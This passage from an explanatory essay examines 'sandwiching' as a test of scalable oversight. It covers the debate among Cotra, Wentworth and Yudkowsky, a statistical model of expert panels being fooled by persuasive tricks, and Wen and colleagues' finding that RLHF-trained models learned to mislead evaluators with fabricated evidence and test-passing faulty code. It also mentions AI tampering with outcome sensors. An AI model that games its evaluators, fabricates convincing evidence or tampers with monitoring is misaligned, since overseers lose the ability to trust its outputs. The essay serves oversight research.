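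But sandwiching also measures how much of the gap to experts a method has closed, and a faulty answer key can badly distort that measurement. If the key comes from experts who are right 85% of the time, and a method raises non-experts' true accuracy from 55% to 95%, the non-experts overtake the experts. Their score against the key rises only from 49% to 81%, though, so they appear to have closed 63% of the gap to a perfect score.

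The distortion can also favour the method. If the key's author and the AI assistant both learned the same mistake from a textbook, a person who trusts the assistant earns a mark for repeating it, while a person who finds newer evidence loses one. Unless we assume that errors in the key and errors in the answers are independent, a score of 90% on this key could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 75% to 95%.

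Some questions may have no right answer. One critic of Cotra's sandwiching proposal imagined lay supervisors who oppose abortion and experts who support access to it. If the supervisors' model ended up agreeing with the experts, it would be odd to call this a success, because the supervisors may just have different values.

### Whether success carries over to harder tasks

Even with a perfect answer key, a high score supports the method only if experts did not help produce that score. For example, if a company had already trained its model on doctors' corrections, laypeople might get sound medical advice from it because of the doctors' supervision rather than the method under test.

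The hardest premise to defend is that a successful method will keep working once no expert can check the result. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised the main objection when Cotra published her proposal. He argued that a model trained on human feedback learns to produce whatever looks good to its supervisors, which may not be good. He expected any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback to fail. He also worried that such projects would produce the most impressive demonstrations, because what looks good to supervisors would also look good to investors and engineers.

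Wentworth exempted sandwiching from this criticism because the experts can catch answers that only look good. He thought sandwiching was the most promising part of the proposal, but gave an 80% chance that nobody could make it work across many fields without a major conceptual advance. He compared the problem to a business owner hiring a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner understands the business's needs but not the law, while the lawyer has the opposite problem. People have faced this problem for centuries, yet Wentworth expected an owner with legal expertise to get a much better contract.

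Cotra agreed that work which looks good without being good is a major problem. But she thought researchers had tried sandwiching too little to know how hard it was, and that trying it could reveal which ideas were missing and help researchers find them. Engineers often learn by building prototypes, and she wanted AI researchers to practise supervising models that knew more than they did while mistakes were still tolerable.

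She also gave a reason to expect the methods to carry over. She saw no particular reason why tools would stop working when a model went from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better, if the same tools had already helped people at several levels of ability match better-informed people in several fields.

This is a good argument for tasks slightly beyond the experts, but a much weaker one for tasks far beyond them. A method might close 90% of the gap on school-level medical questions, 70% on questions for medical students and 40% on questions for specialists. Its average of 67% would look encouraging, but the decline would suggest that it would soon fail as questions got harder. Researchers can check for such a decline by testing each method at several levels of difficulty.

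A sandwiching experiment needs experts who understand the answer, so it can't reproduce the kind of difficulty that arises when an AI designs a drug using biology that nobody understands.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI alignment researcher, saw sandwiching as a way to build a system that does not fool people who are easy to fool, while people who are harder to fool check whether it succeeded. He added that this works only if developers don't try too many times or use too capable a system. If a company tests 100 training methods on the same panel of experts and keeps the one with the highest score, it may have found the method that best exploits the panel's mistakes.

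### Choosing the output that a panel likes best

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose an AI produces many plans, and a panel's score for each plan is the sum of three independent parts:

- *True quality* has a variance of 1.
- *Shared error*, which affects all the judges equally, has a variance of 0.5.
- *Individual error* has a variance of 1 for one judge, so its variance for the average of *k* judges is 1/*k*.

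Each part follows a bell curve with an average of zero. The organisers choose the plan with the highest score out of 100.

The highest of 100 values from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With one judge, the total variance is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the winning plan scores 3.96 on average. Each part contributes to that score in proportion to its variance. True quality is 40% of the variance, so it contributes 1.59, and shared error is 20%, so it contributes 0.79. In general:

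expected quality of the chosen plan = 2.51 / √(1 + 0.5 + 1/*k*)

The expected shared error is half of this, because its variance is half as large.

| Number of judges | True quality of the chosen plan | Shared error in its score | Individual error in its score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| No limit | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0 |

Adding judges helps the panel choose better plans, but the chosen plans also benefit more from the judges' shared error. This is because a larger panel is better at finding the plan its members would all like, whether for good reasons or bad ones. Five judges whose shared error has a variance of only 0.25 would choose a plan with an expected quality of 2.08, higher than any number of the original judges could achieve.

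If plan quality and the experts' shared error both follow bell curves, choosing from more plans still leads to a better plan. If an unlimited panel chose from 10,000 plans instead of 100, the expected quality of the chosen plan would rise from 2.05 to 3.14. The expected shared error would also rise, from 1.02 to 1.57, so the panel would overestimate the plan by more.

This reassuring result can fail if the shared error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. Suppose the judges' only error is to be fooled by a persuasive trick, such as a fabricated but convincing clinical trial, which appears in one plan in 1,000 and adds 10 points to the plan's score without improving its quality. If the panel chooses from 100 plans, the chance that at least one contains the trick is only about 10%, and the expected quality of the winner is about 2.3. With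 1,000 plans, the chance rises to 63%. A plan with the trick always wins and is usually no better than average, so the expected quality falls to about 1.4. Adding judges would not help, because the trick fools all of them.

A panel that reads a few plans by a human colleague may never encounter a trick that fools it. An AI company can generate thousands of plans, and training a model on the panel's approval also makes the successful tricks more common.

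### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with ordinary training methods. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. Asking people about every answer would be too expensive, so developers usually train on an automatic prediction of their approval.

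The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. For the first model, they tried two training signals, one predicting how people would judge answers to this kind of question and the other predicting which chatbot replies people generally prefer. They rewarded the second model when its programs passed the two simplest available tests, because people checking a program also tended to write a few simple tests.

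They then asked 35 freelancers to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per question, with the text in front of them, or ten minutes per program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before training | After | Wrong outputs approved, before training | After |
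| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. A company that looked only at approval would have concluded that its models were improving.

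The trained models' wrong answers were harder to recognise. Their arguments were more consistent, and their fabricated evidence was more convincing. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and had an error that was easy to find.

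A larger panel would probably not have solved this. Depending on the task and training signal, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the training, so the problem was widespread. In the worst case, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong even more often.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct. Those models improved at the tasks, and they misled people far less when they were wrong. This suggests that training for approval caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

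The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to exploit human weaknesses, but weaker evidence about how well expert panels would resist it. The evaluators had little time and could not discuss the outputs, and the researchers did not compare people with different levels of expertise. Specialists with several days might have caught many of the errors. But the models were tiny by current standards, and a stronger model could produce errors that are much harder to find.

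### Ways to expose a shared error

Organisers can use evidence other than the panel's verdict to discover that its members share an error. They can follow up what happens after the decision, ask people not involved in the selection, or check parts of the work directly.

Later outcomes are useful even when each one is a noisy measure of quality. In the example with unlimited judges, the chosen plans average 3.07 in score but only 2.05 in true quality. Suppose a hospital follows 25 such plans, and luck adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each outcome. If scores and outcomes are on the same scale, the average outcome will be about 1.02 below the average score, with a standard error of about 0.23. The hospital could then be confident that the panel was overestimating the plans, although it could not tell which plans were bad.

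But outcomes can come too late. Patients may already have died by the time the hospital notices the pattern, and some decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous AI, may not offer 25 chances to learn. Cotra also worried that a sufficiently capable AI could tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to measure outcomes.

A fresh panel can give a warning sooner. If its members share none of the first panel's errors, its average score for the chosen plans will be 2.05 instead of 3.07. If they share half of the original error, it will be 2.56, which is still a clear drop. If they have the same training and the same blind spots, the score will stay at 3.07 and falsely confirm the first panel's verdict. (With a small first panel, the score would drop even if the two panels shared every bias, because the selection would also have favoured plans that benefited from individual errors.)

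For this reason, the fresh panel should include people whose training differs from the first panel's. The company also must not use the fresh panel's scores to choose or train models, because it would then find work that both panels mistakenly rate highly.

Partial checks can find errors without anyone judging the whole work. A pharmacist can compare the doses in a treatment plan with a reference book, and a programmer can run tests that the model's developers have kept secret. The programming problems in Wen and colleagues' experiment came with an average of 34 tests, while evaluators typically wrote three to five. Some programs that the evaluators had approved failed the full set. But the two simple tests used to train the model were also a partial check, and the model learned to pass them without writing correct programs more often.

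Organisers can also have experts check a random sample much more thoroughly than they could check everything. The audit of 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam estimated the disagreement rate to within about four percentage points, which was enough to show that the five-minute reviews had let many doubtful answers through. Sampling works only if someone can judge the sampled work when given more time.

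Testing a check on deliberately planted faults may not show how well it will catch faults that arise in training. One group of researchers developed a *probe*, a program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect misbehaviour. It was almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write such code in certain situations. When Wen and colleagues used a similar probe on their own models' faulty programs, it did little better than chance. A panel that finds every planted error could likewise miss errors that a model has learned to hide, so its organisers should also test it on real errors found through outcomes or hidden tests.
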